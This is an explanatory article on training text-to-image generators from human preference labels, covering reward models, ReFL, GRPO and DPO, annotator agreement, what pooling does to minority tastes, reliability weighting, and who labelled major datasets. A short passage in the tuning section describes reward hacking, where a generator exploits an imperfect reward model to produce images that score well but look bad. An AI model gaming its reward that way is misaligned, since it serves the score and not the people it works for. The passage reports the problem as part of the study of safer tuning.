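# General and Specialist Annotators in the Training of Text-to-Image Models

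## How human preferences train an image generator

A text-to-image model, or generator, produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, FLUX and DALL-E. Developers usually build a generator in two stages. They first train it to imitate a very large collection of captioned images, then tune it on human judgements, most often about which of two pictures for the same prompt is better. The judges may be users of an image service, paid crowd workers or staff at an annotation company, or they may be designers, artists or photographers. The choice of judges matters because tuning pushes the generator towards the kinds of pictures they prefer.

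Most current generators work by removing noise. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) describe two processes in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*. In the forward process, random noise is gradually added to a real image until nothing of the image is left. In the reverse process, a neural network learns to remove the noise step by step, guided by the caption. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, settling the layout early and the details late. In a newer variant, flow matching, the network learns which direction to move in to get from noise to an image. The same prompt produces different pictures from different starting noise, so people can choose between them.

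The first stage doesn't measure whether the person who typed the prompt would like the result. The network does well in training if it can restore the images in the collection, including the bad ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) add in *ImageReward* that the training data are noisy and differ from the prompts people type. When their annotators inspected outputs of an early version of Stable Diffusion, they found distorted, missing or extra body parts in about 21% of the images. Other common faults were wrong numbers of objects and colours on the wrong object.

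### From choices to a reward

Developers usually start by collecting prompts, preferably ones that real people wrote, and having one or more generators make several images for each. A person then compares the images. Each comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of two images for the same prompt and a label marking the one the person preferred. Developers could ask for scores out of ten instead, but *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, notes that people's comparisons of images are often more reliable than their absolute scores. Developers can also split a ranking into pairs, so one person who ranks nine images supplies up to 36 pairs.

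The next step is to fit a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an image and returns a single number, the reward. Nearly all reward models for images rest on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two images for the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

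The function σ, the logistic function, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the reward model gives image A a score of 1.2 and image B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is σ(0.8), or about 0.69. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37, and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17, and training moves the scores closer together, with a gradient more than twice as large. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same result, because the loss depends only on the difference. The loss also has no term for the annotator, so labels from people with different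 tastes all go into one score.

Some developers let annotators declare a tie. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) treats a tie as a target of 50% for each image, so training draws the two scores towards each other. The paper's reward model, PickScore, is still widely used.

More preference data helps at this stage. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a reward model on different numbers of votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare the outputs of anonymous models. They then used each version to tune the same generator. The tuned generator beat the untuned one in 53.7% of comparisons when the reward model had seen 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000, and 64.2% with about 5.6 million. An AI judge made these comparisons, and each figure comes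 from a single training run. Most of the gain came from the first 100,000 votes, but a source that can supply millions of labels still starts with an advantage over one that can supply thousands.

### Four ways to use the signal

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which leaves the generator unchanged. The generator makes N images for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. When Kirstain and colleagues did this with varied noise and slightly varied prompts, human raters preferred PickScore's selection to the generator's ordinary output in 71.4% of cases. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) tested only whether the image showed the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. According to two automatic judges, a single image from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was correct for 41.2% of 398 prompts. Choosing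 the best of 16 with PickScore raised this only to 46.5%, although at least one of the 16 was correct for 75.6% of the prompts. Choosing with a general model of images and text, which was asked whether each picture showed what the prompt described, raised it to 58.8%. PickScore is therefore quite good at finding pictures people like but rather poor at finding correct ones. Best-of-16 also takes about 16 times as much computing as generating one image, for every prompt.

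The alternative is to change the generator itself, most directly by back-propagating through the reward model. Because the reward model is a neural network, one can calculate how a small change in the image would raise its score, and then how a small change in the generator would produce that change in the image. Doing this through every denoising step takes too much memory. ReFL (reward feedback learning), which Xu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward, avoids this by back-propagating through only one step. The generator runs without recording its calculations up to a randomly chosen late step. It then records one further step and predicts the finished image from there. The reward model scores this prediction, and the correction passes back through that step. ReFL uses late steps because, although good images begin to stand out after about 15 of 40 steps, the scores reliably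 show how each image will turn out only after about 30. Human judges preferred the tuned generator to the original in about 59% of comparisons on real users' prompts.

Tuning of this sort has a well-known danger. The reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and a generator that pursues its score hard enough will find images that score well and look bad. This is reward hacking. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model:

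maximise: average reward − β × KL(tuned generator ‖ starting generator).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another and is zero when they are the same. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ouyang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a closed-form solution in which the ideal tuned generator produces each image with its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

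When β is small, a mild majority preference among annotators can lead the tuned generator to make the preferred image almost every time. Suppose the starting generator is equally likely to make images A and B from the earlier example, where A scores 0.8 higher. With β = 1, the tuned generator makes A about 2.2 times as often as B, a split of 69 to 31, which matches how people's choices divide under the Bradley–Terry model. With β = 0.1, the ratio is e^8, or nearly 3,000 to 1, so the generator almost never makes B, though people would choose it about three times in ten.

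Reinforcement learning pursues the same objective by trial and error. The method that now dominates research is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adapted to flow-matching generators. For each prompt the generator makes a group of images, and each image's reward counts only relative to its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

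If four images score 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the steps that led to the last image more likely and those that led to the first less likely, with a cap on the size of each change. Flow matching follows a fixed path from a given starting noise, so Flow-GRPO adds fresh noise during generation to produce different paths to compare.

The Flow-GRPO experiments also compared training with and without the penalty. When the reward was a detector that checked objects and positions, the generator reached 95% accuracy either way, but a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. When the reward was PickScore, removing the penalty did no visible harm to quality, but the outputs converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. The PickScore result is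 more troubling for a study of annotators because the score did not reveal the problem. *DanceGRPO* (2025) adapted GRPO to image and video generators at about the same time, and Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers that followed. Qwen-Image, a major open generator from Alibaba, uses GRPO.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. The closed-form solution above can be turned round, so that an image's reward equals β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a preference pair both images share the prompt, so this term cancels. What remains is the Bradley–Terry loss with the generator's own probabilities in place of scores:

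loss = −log σ( β log[p(preferred) / p_start(preferred)] − β log[p(rejected) / p_start(rejected)] ).

Here p is the probability under the generator being trained, and p_start is the probability under the starting model. These probabilities require too much computation when an image is generated over many steps. Diffusion-DPO, the usual version for images, therefore adds noise to both pictures and compares how well the two models remove it. Stability AI used Diffusion-DPO to tune Stable Diffusion 3.

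People often call these methods reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although DPO is not strictly reinforcement learning. The methods differ in a way that matters for choosing annotators. In ordinary DPO, the generator learns only from images that people have looked at. With ReFL or GRPO, the reward model predicts how annotators would judge images that nobody has seen, and reward hacking exploits errors in those predictions.

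### Who labels, and what a label expresses

Annotators fall into two broad kinds. General annotators are users, crowd workers or lay contractors who label images without having been chosen for visual training. Specialist annotators have professional or academic training in design, art or photography, and developers choose them for it. User annotators are general annotators who wrote the prompt and judge the images for their own purposes. On the Pick-a-Pic website, for instance, people typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie; a new image then replaced the one they had rejected. Kirstain and colleagues argue that such people know what they had in mind when they wrote the prompt, which no hired annotator can know.

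The word "expert" does not reliably indicate what kind of annotator a study used. Xu and colleagues call their annotators experts because an annotation company trained them in the labelling rules, while the experts in Kirstain and colleagues' study were the researchers' friends and co-workers. Neither paper reports that its experts had any training in art or design.

Any annotator's preference label is a single bit that records which image the person chose, but not why. Suppose the prompt asks for a watercolour of a red bicycle against a white wall. One image shows a red bicycle with a buckled wheel, and another shows a flawless, beautifully composed blue one. A person who picks the red bicycle has put fit to the prompt first. A person who picks the blue one may have objected to the defective wheel, or may find the picture lovelier as a matter of taste.

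Instructions to annotators can change how much each quality counts in a preference label. In their guide, Xu and colleagues tell annotators to rate alignment (fit to the prompt), fidelity and harmlessness separately before ranking the images, and say that fidelity and harmlessness usually outweigh alignment. The resulting labels therefore partly reflect the priorities of the guide's writers. The fidelity rating covers both errors in the image and whether it is pleasing to look at, so even the separate ratings mix defects with taste.

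Free votes also mix several criteria, and Ban and colleagues found that they gave too little weight to how well an image matched its prompt. They tuned FLUX.2-dev, a large open generator, with a reward model trained only on Arena votes, and an AI judge preferred the result to the untuned model in just 50.7% of comparisons. Tuning only on a checklist of requested content did worse, at 36.6%. Combining the two reached 58.9%, and adding a check against unrequested additions, applied only where the prompt called for strict obedience, raised the figure to 64.2%. The remaining failures included garbled, unrequested lettering and photographic realism in response to prompts for storybook illustrations. After further work on these faults, the tuned model gained 69 points on Arena's public leaderboard, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. Arena runs the leaderboard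 and collected the training votes on the same site, so the gain shows success only with that site's users.

Different people may be better judges of different things. Anyone can check whether an image shows five red apples. If a prompt is vague, the person who wrote it is better placed to judge whether the image shows what they meant. If it names a printing technique or a style of lighting, a specialist may be the only one who can tell whether the image matches. Training in drawing may help a person notice faulty perspective, though a fault that only specialists notice may not bother the user. There is no outside standard for taste, and a specialist's preference is evidence of what other people want only to the extent that it predicts their choices.

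### Measuring agreement

Claims about who judges better usually rest on how much people agree, and researchers report agreement in several ways. Suppose Ana and Ben compare three images two at a time. Ana ranks them A, B, C, and Ben ranks them A, C, B. They choose the same image in two of the three comparisons and disagree on B versus C.

- Pairwise agreement is the share of comparisons on which two annotators choose the same image, here 2/3. Two people tossing coins would reach 1/2.
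- Kendall's tau compares whole rankings. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by all pairs: (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1.
- Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance and can handle many annotators and missing labels. It equals 1 minus observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Say Ana clicked left, right, left and Ben left, right, right. They disagreed on 1/3 of the comparisons. Two clicks drawn at random from the pool of three lefts and three rights differ with probability 3/5, so alpha is 1 − (1/3)/(3/5) = 0.44. In a large sample with balanced clicks the chance term would be 1/2, and the same agreement would give 0.33.

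Raw agreement therefore overstates how consistent annotators are. In ImageReward, two annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time on a test of 778 pairs, which corresponds to an alpha of only about 0.3. Two researchers agreed 71.2% of the time. Bhatnagar's labellers instead judged whether an image satisfied a simple prompt about objects, colours and positions. Two of them agreed on 98 of 100 images, or 0.95 on Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure. The tasks differ in several ways, but the gap is consistent with people largely sharing a standard for whether an image fits a simple prompt, and much less of one for overall preference.

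High agreement among annotators is limited evidence that their labels are useful. Annotators who went to the same art school might agree almost perfectly and still choose images that most users would not, while disagreement among users may accurately reflect their different preferences. To decide whose labels to collect, a developer needs to compare how well each group's labels predict the choices of the people who will use the images, separately for fit, defects and taste.

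## What a reward model learns when annotators disagree

When two annotators choose different images for the same prompt, one of them may have made a mistake, such as clicking carelessly or overlooking a sixth finger, or they may have different tastes. Collecting more votes on each pair helps correct mistakes, but when tastes differ it only shows more reliably which taste is more common among the annotators. The labels look the same in both cases, so a developer who pools them treats differences in taste as errors.

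### More votes, better labels

Suppose that one image in every pair really is better, and that each lay annotator picks it 65% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of five annotators is right when three, four or five of them are, which happens in 33.6%, 31.2% and 11.6% of cases, for a total of about 76%. With seven annotators the majority is right about 80% of the time, and with nine, 83%. Seven lay annotators can therefore match one specialist who is right 80% of the time, and they cost less if the specialist is paid more than seven times as much per label.

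The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if each voter is right more often than not, adding independent voters brings the probability that the majority is right as close to certainty as one likes. If the annotators all judge small thumbnails on a phone, however, their votes are not independent. They will tend to miss the same mangled hand, and the ninth vote adds little to the first.

The same numbers could arise even if the lay annotators make no mistakes. In 65% of their votes, they might choose the image that specialists reject because they like it better, perhaps for its stronger colours. The majority vote of five lay annotators would then agree with the specialists on 24% of pairs, that of nine on 17%, and that of 101 on roughly one in a thousand. Adding votes makes the label more certain but moves it further from the specialists' view. The label is still right if users share the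 lay annotators' taste.

A developer cannot tell from agreement rates which of these situations holds. In the ImageReward test, two annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time. This would happen if everyone shared the same taste but erred on about 22% of pairs, since 0.777² + 0.223² = 0.653. It would also happen if nobody erred, but 78% of people preferred one image in each pair and 22% preferred the other.

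Showing the same people the same pair again would distinguish the two populations. People in the population that errs would contradict their earlier choice about 35% of the time, while those in the other population never would. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) provides a little evidence of this kind, from one annotator who rescored a set of AI images after six months. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.54 on weighted Cohen's kappa, and most changes were of a single step on the scale. The annotator seems to have grown stricter about errors in how the images represented people and things. One annotator is thin evidence, but the result suggests that some of the disagreement between people would also appear when one person judges the same images twice.

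Repeated ratings can also be used to filter annotators. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of aesthetic ratings, dropped 16 of 145 annotators based on several checks, including how much a person's two ratings of the same image differed. This check doesn't exclude people for unusual taste if their ratings are consistent.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes annotation problems of error, where a person did not follow the instructions, from those of identity, where the person does not belong to the population whose judgement the developer wants. Retraining can fix error, but a problem of identity calls for different annotators. For example, a professional designer may label images without error for a product aimed at hobbyists, but still be the wrong annotator because the developer wants hobbyists' judgement.

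### What pooling does to a minority

Suppose that for some prompt 60% of annotators favour image A, each choosing it over B with probability 0.9. The other 40% choose A with probability only 0.2. The pooled rate is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62,

and the reward model fits it with a gap of ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49 in favour of A. It would learn the same gap from a population of lukewarm people who all chose A 62% of the time. No such person exists in this example. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the reward as belonging to a "mythical user".

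Tuning with a small penalty then magnifies the gap. If the model starts out equally likely to produce either image, a penalty weight of 0.1 raises the odds of A to more than 130 to 1, or about 99% of the output. Two in five annotators would choose the other image four times in five, but they almost never see it.

A better reward model would not prevent this. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that if 51% of people prefer one answer, a model trained to maximise reward, with no penalty for departing from the starting model, gives that answer every time, even if the reward is perfect. The usual penalty adds its own bias towards what the starting model already did. If the untuned generator makes A only one time in ten, a penalty weight of 1 leaves A at about 15% of the output, although people choose it 62% of the time.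 Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the model gives each answer as often as people prefer it. On two language models this reduced their measure of mismatch by 29% and 41%. Matching is not obviously the right aim, though, because a user who wants one picture may be better served by the popular one than by one drawn in proportion to the votes.

Pooling also loses information about how strong preferences are. Suppose the 60% choose A with probability 0.85, and the 40% choose B with probability 0.98. The pooled rate for A is 51.8%, still above half. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the minority's reward gap is 3.89 in favour of B and the majority's is only 1.73 in favour of A, so the average reward favours B by 0.52. An annotator can choose an image at most 100% of the time, so an intense preference affects the pooled rate little more than a firm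 one does.

By this arithmetic, specialists' labels have little effect when they are pooled with many more general ones. Suppose a developer adds 10,000 specialist comparisons to 990,000 general ones, and that on some kind of image general annotators choose A 65% of the time and specialists 10%. The specialists lower the pooled rate by about half a percentage point. For their labels to have a real effect, the developer would need to weight them more heavily or train on them separately.

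### Do mixed tastes make images bland?

In the Bradley–Terry model, only certain conditions lead a generator trained on everyone's preferences to make pictures that nobody loves. That outcome is a common complaint, and the image-software company Krea has argued along these lines against training on a "global" preference.

Suppose half the annotators want a photograph and half want an ink drawing. Each person gives a reward of 2 to their favourite, 0 to the other group's favourite, and c to a compromise that looks partly photographed and partly drawn. When the compromise meets the photograph, it wins with probability

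½ [σ(c − 2) + σ(c)],

where one term comes from the people who love photographs and the other from those who love drawings. By symmetry it does equally well against the drawing.

At c = 1 the compromise beats either favourite exactly half the time. It wins about 60% of the time at c = 1.5 and only 40% at c = 0.5. After tuning from equal odds with a penalty weight of 0.1, the generator makes the compromise 96% of the time at c = 1.5 and about 1% of the time at c = 0.5. Tuning therefore favours the compromise if people like it more than half as much as their favourite. Calling the compromise bland seems a little unfair in that case, because its average reward is also higher, at 1.5 against 1 when c = 1.5.

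When c is below 1, the generator divides its output between photographs and drawings, but a small difference in group size can upset that balance. If the groups were split 55% to 45%, the tuned generator would make the larger group's favourite more than four times as often as the smaller group's. The danger here is that one taste crowds out another, rather than that the images become bland.

With three groups of people, a bland option can win even though its average reward is lower. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about the length of summaries. A third of people value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third reverse these values, and the rest give 1 to medium and 0 to both long and short. Long and short each have an average reward of 1.33, against 1 for medium, yet medium wins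 when the summaries are compared in pairs. Two groups mildly prefer medium to long and one strongly prefers long, so their combined choices narrowly favor medium.

Medium summaries win only 50.3% of comparisons. But with a penalty weight of 0.1 and equal starting odds, a model tuned on the pooled reward would produce them 36% of the time, compared with less than 2% for one tuned on the average reward. Image models could therefore become bland where many people mildly prefer a middling style and several smaller groups strongly want different things.

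### The voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a single reward model learns in general when annotators disagree. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They proved that a single Bradley–Terry reward, fitted to unlimited comparisons, ranks the alternatives by their Borda count, an old voting rule. An image's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other images in the set.

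The reason is fairly simple. At the point where the training loss is lowest, each image's predicted wins must equal its actual wins:

Σ σ(r(A) − r(X)) = Σ P(A preferred to X), summed over all images X.

The left side rises with r(A), so an image with more wins must have a higher score.

Suppose annotators rank three images without making errors, and 60% rank them A, B, C while 40% rank them B, C, A.

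| Image | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first, although a majority would choose A over either rival. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts this among the failures that RLHF inherits from the Borda count. Whether it is a failure here is debatable, since 40% of annotators rank A last and none rank B last.

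The ranking also depends on which images the annotators happened to see, which is harder to defend. If A and B appear equally often and C makes up less than a fifth of the images shown, B has fewer easy wins and A comes first, even though nobody's taste has changed. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO has the same weakness and that unlimited data does not remove it. They also estimated rewards from the answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. A different mix of alternatives could change the ranking for 306 of the questions and the top answer for 136. So a developer who trains one reward model on specialists' labels and another on users' labels learns rather little about the two groups unless both judged the same images.

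Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda voting also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, the 60% could move A to first place by claiming to prefer C to B. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but people with a stake in the result might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average reward if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every image. That condition fits mistakes better than taste, since someone who loves ink drawings will score every ink drawing higher. They also prove that, in general, the ranking by average reward cannot be recovered from comparisons without information about the annotators.

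Gölz and colleagues measure how bad the loss can get with distortion, which is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average a method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. Distortion depends on how sharply choices follow preferences. Suppose a person who values one image at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If each annotator supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below 2.5. The Borda count, which is the limit of RLHF without a penalty, can do worse, but never worse than about 6.4. When training must also stay close to the starting model, the worst-case distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with the sharpness of choice. These bounds describe contrived populations and do not predict what happens with real annotators.

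An alternative called Nash learning achieves the 2.5 with or without that restriction. It does not use scores. Its goal is a generator whose outputs win, on average, at least half their comparisons against those of any other permitted generator. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies this idea to diffusion models. Nash learning does not in itself protect minorities. In the three-image example, the generator would make only A, which 40% of people like least.

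### When reliability weighting mistakes taste for error

Developers can also try to improve crowd labels by giving some annotators more weight than others. The classic method comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which aimed to estimate error rates in patient records without knowing the patients' true condition. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, usually the majority vote. It then estimates each annotator's error rate against those guesses, revises the labels with more weight on the accurate annotators, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. In the simplest case, an annotator of accuracy a gets a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)). That is 2.20 for an accuracy of 0.9 and 0.62 for 0.65, so one annotator at 0.9 outvotes three at 0.65.

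Estimating each annotator's reliability works well where a true answer exists. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of them adversarial. With three votes per item, majority voting recovered 81.2% of the true labels and the Dawid–Skene method recovered 88.2%. Without the adversaries, the advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points, which means that much of the gain came from identifying annotators who answered against the rest.

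That strength becomes a fault in matters of taste. Suppose the two groups from the pooling example split the same way on many pairs. The method treats the majority's choice as the truth, estimates the minority's accuracy at about 0.2, and gives them a weight of −1.39, so a minority annotator's vote for B counts as evidence for A. Simple pooling kept the disagreement in the data as a rate of 62%, whereas reweighting would make A a near-certain answer.

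Methods built for pairwise comparisons carry the same risk. Crowd-BT, an extension of the Bradley–Terry model, gives each worker a quality η between 0 and 1 and assumes

P(A preferred to B) = η σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − η) σ(r(B) − r(A)).

At η = 0.5, the worker's choices carry no information. According to *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), workers with a systematic bias end up near that value, so their votes have little effect. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, instead multiply the reward gap by a competence that runs from 1 to −1, and call a worker at −1 "adversarial". A person whose taste was consistently opposite to the majority's would also score −1. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) makes explicit the assumption that the majority is right, describing the least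 reliable workers as those who answer against "the majority (truth)".

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested how well methods of combining labels work when groups of annotators disagree, using a simulation in which they knew every annotator's real opinion. They created 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in another, and gave each of 500 items five labels. As the groups differed on more items, majority voting, Dawid–Skene and three related methods remained accurate about the larger group's opinions but became steadily less accurate about the smaller group's. One standard method's estimates of annotators' competence correlated at only 0.58 with their true competence, so a developer who relied on it could easily mistake careful annotators for careless ones. The correlation was 0.81 for the researchers' own method, which estimates a separate true label for each group.

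Reliability checks already shape image data. Annotators for *HPSv3* (2025), a widely used reward model, first had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Someone who shares the artists' preference on 90% of pairs would pass about 96% of the time, while someone who shares it on 65% would pass about 12% of the time, however careful they are. The test therefore screens for taste as well as attention. Training then used only pairs on which confidence among annotators exceeded 95%, which removes many of the pairs that divide people. This selection makes the labels cleaner but removes much of the difference between lay and specialist tastes, so the labels cannot be used to measure it.

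Rapidata, a platform that gathers quick votes on images from large numbers of people, gives each voter a reliability score. *Agreement Is Not Fidelity* (2026) explains that the score reflects how much the platform trusts a voter, and that the data include no identifier linking one person's votes. A researcher therefore cannot tell a careless voter from a consistent one with unusual taste.

The same person may judge some qualities of an image better than others, so a single reliability number for each annotator would be too crude even with perfect records. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that models of annotator reliability usually hold this number fixed across all contexts.

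### Modelling several groups instead of one average

If a single reward hides differences between annotators, developers can try to model those differences. How much they can model depends on what information the dataset includes about the annotators.

The distributional method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose can detect that relevant information is missing from preference data, even when nothing is known about the annotators. It gives each output a range of scores, described for instance by a mean and a variance, instead of one number. They tried it on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The outputs themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. For images, a wide range would flag pictures whose appeal depends on the viewer, but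 it would not show which viewers like them.

Finding groups of annotators with different tastes requires knowing which choices came from the same person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of at least three items are necessary. ImageReward's annotators supplied such rankings, but splitting them into anonymous pairs removes the record of which pairs came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues show that even two comparisons by the same person allow a partial correction to DPO. If every group labels every pair, DPO can recover the policy with the best average reward, but only by discarding all pairs on which the groups disagree. In a test on chatbot data with three simulated tastes, discarding those pairs raised agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO,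 and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model.

Throwing away every disputed pair wastes data. Shirali and colleagues suggest a more practical method, which is to train one reward model per group, average their scores, and use the average to relabel the data. For a developer whose annotators include both designers and users, this method has the added advantage of requiring an explicit decision about how much each group counts. With simple pooling, each group's influence depends on how many labels it happened to provide. Shirali and colleagues favour weighting each person equally, but regard the choice as a social question as much as a technical one.

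Annotators can be grouped without a questionnaire. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters them by how often they agree with one another, which might reveal that some designers choose more like hobbyists than like other designers. This is useful because designers also disagree among themselves, so a single "specialist" reward would still average different preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) infers a new person's reward from a few of their choices, and *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) pursues personal rewards for images. A personal reward removes the need to choose between groups, provided the generator can produce different images for different people.

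Dividing annotators into groups requires more data, especially when a group is small. In simulations by Ivey and colleagues, it took five labels per item to reach 92% accuracy about the opinions of a group that made up 30% of annotators, and more than fifteen for a group that made up 10%. And dividing people by a trait such as age or profession helps only if the trait is correlated with their taste. When Ivey and colleagues tested their method on real ratings of text by people of known age, race, gender and education, it improved predictions of what each group found polite but made no significant difference to predictions of what each group found offensive.

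### How much difference would matter

The voting example can be used to estimate roughly when specialists become a worse guide than users to what users want. Suppose the target is the users' settled preference on each pair, and specialists' settled preference is the opposite on a share d of pairs. A specialist who reports the specialist view correctly 80% of the time then matches the users with probability 0.8 − 0.6d. If d is 10%, that is 74%, slightly below the 76% from a majority vote of five users who are each right 65% of the time. Adding specialists can raise their figure to at most 1 − d. Nine users reach 83%, so they outperform even an unlimited panel of specialists once d exceeds about 17%. Below that, specialists can be the better guide, particularly if users' votes are noisy or users share the same blind spots. The value of d has to be measured, and it probably differs between fit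 to the prompt, visible defects and taste. Measuring it requires both groups to judge the same images, preferably with some pairs repeated so that inconsistency within each group is not mistaken for a difference between them.

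## Who labelled the main preference datasets

Most public preference data for images come from general annotators, and each team has collected labels on its own prompts and images. In some datasets, users chose the images they liked. In others, contract staff or crowd workers passed a test and then followed written priorities, so their labels reflect those priorities as well as their own taste.

### Contract staff and their instructions

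For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues selected 10,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of users' prompts and the Stable Diffusion images made from them. An annotation company supplied the annotators, 95.8% of whom had at least a college education. Candidates studied a guide and took a test, and Xu and colleagues rejected those whose answers agreed too little with those of the researchers and the other annotators.

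Each prompt went to one annotator, who put it into a category, scored its four to nine images from 1 to 7, and then dragged the images into five slots from best to worst. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the scores, and an inspector checked the work. Two months of annotation produced 8,878 usable prompts and 136,892 pairs, or about 15 pairs per prompt. Because all the pairs for a prompt come from one person's ranking, the dataset contains far fewer independent judgements than pairs.

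The staff read the English prompts alongside a machine translation into Chinese. If they met an unfamiliar artist or style, they could search for examples or leave the phrase unresolved and judge the image as a whole. They probably met such references fairly often. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found in *Human Preference Score v2* that about 15% of DiffusionDB prompts name one illustrator, Greg Rutkowski. Someone with art training would be more likely to know whether an image resembles his work.

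Wu and colleagues removed many such requests from HPD v2, the dataset they used to train the reward model HPS v2. They had ChatGPT rewrite each DiffusionDB prompt as one plain sentence and added captions of ordinary photographs. A request for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting by two named artists became "a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis". The new prompts were easier for annotators to follow but contained fewer details that only a trained person could check.

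The HPD v2 team consisted of 50 labellers and seven checkers, most of them between 25 and 35 years old. Applicants ranked 300 groups of images as a test, and Wu and colleagues hired 61% of them. Someone whose rankings differed from the checkers' could still get the job by explaining them well, so unusual taste was less likely to disqualify an applicant than in ImageReward's test. Each of the 107,515 training groups contains four images and was ranked by one labeller, which yields 645,090 comparisons in total. Each of the 400 test groups was ranked by ten labellers, which adds another 153,000. The comparison of datasets in *HPSv3* lists ten people per image for HPD v2, but that is true only of the test set.

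Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, used a larger crowd for its MHP dataset, described in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The company began with 210 people and disqualified those whose trial answers differed too much from the majority's, which left 170 annotators and 28 inspectors. Three annotators scored each of 918,315 image pairs separately for aesthetics, detail, fit to the prompt and overall quality, and the dataset records their average. The separate scores show whether an image lost because of its looks or its content.

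The annotation guide for HPD v2, like ImageReward's, puts appearance before fit to the prompt. Annotators should choose the more attractive and better-formed image even if the other matches the prompt better, and use the prompt to decide when the two look about equally good. In one example, the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, and the preferred image shows a cat with elf ears rather than a badly malformed alternative. The supplement to *HPSv3* likewise tells annotators not to consider only how well the image matches the text. If a reward model trained on these labels undervalues fit to the prompt, the cause may be the instructions rather than public taste.

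### Crowds, game players and users

In HPDv3, the dataset behind HPSv3, 9 to 19 people voted on each pair. The entry test for annotators drew on 600 pairs that twenty professional artists had labelled. According to the supplement to *HPSv3*, the annotators included college students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. About 56% were women, and 89% were between 18 and 40.

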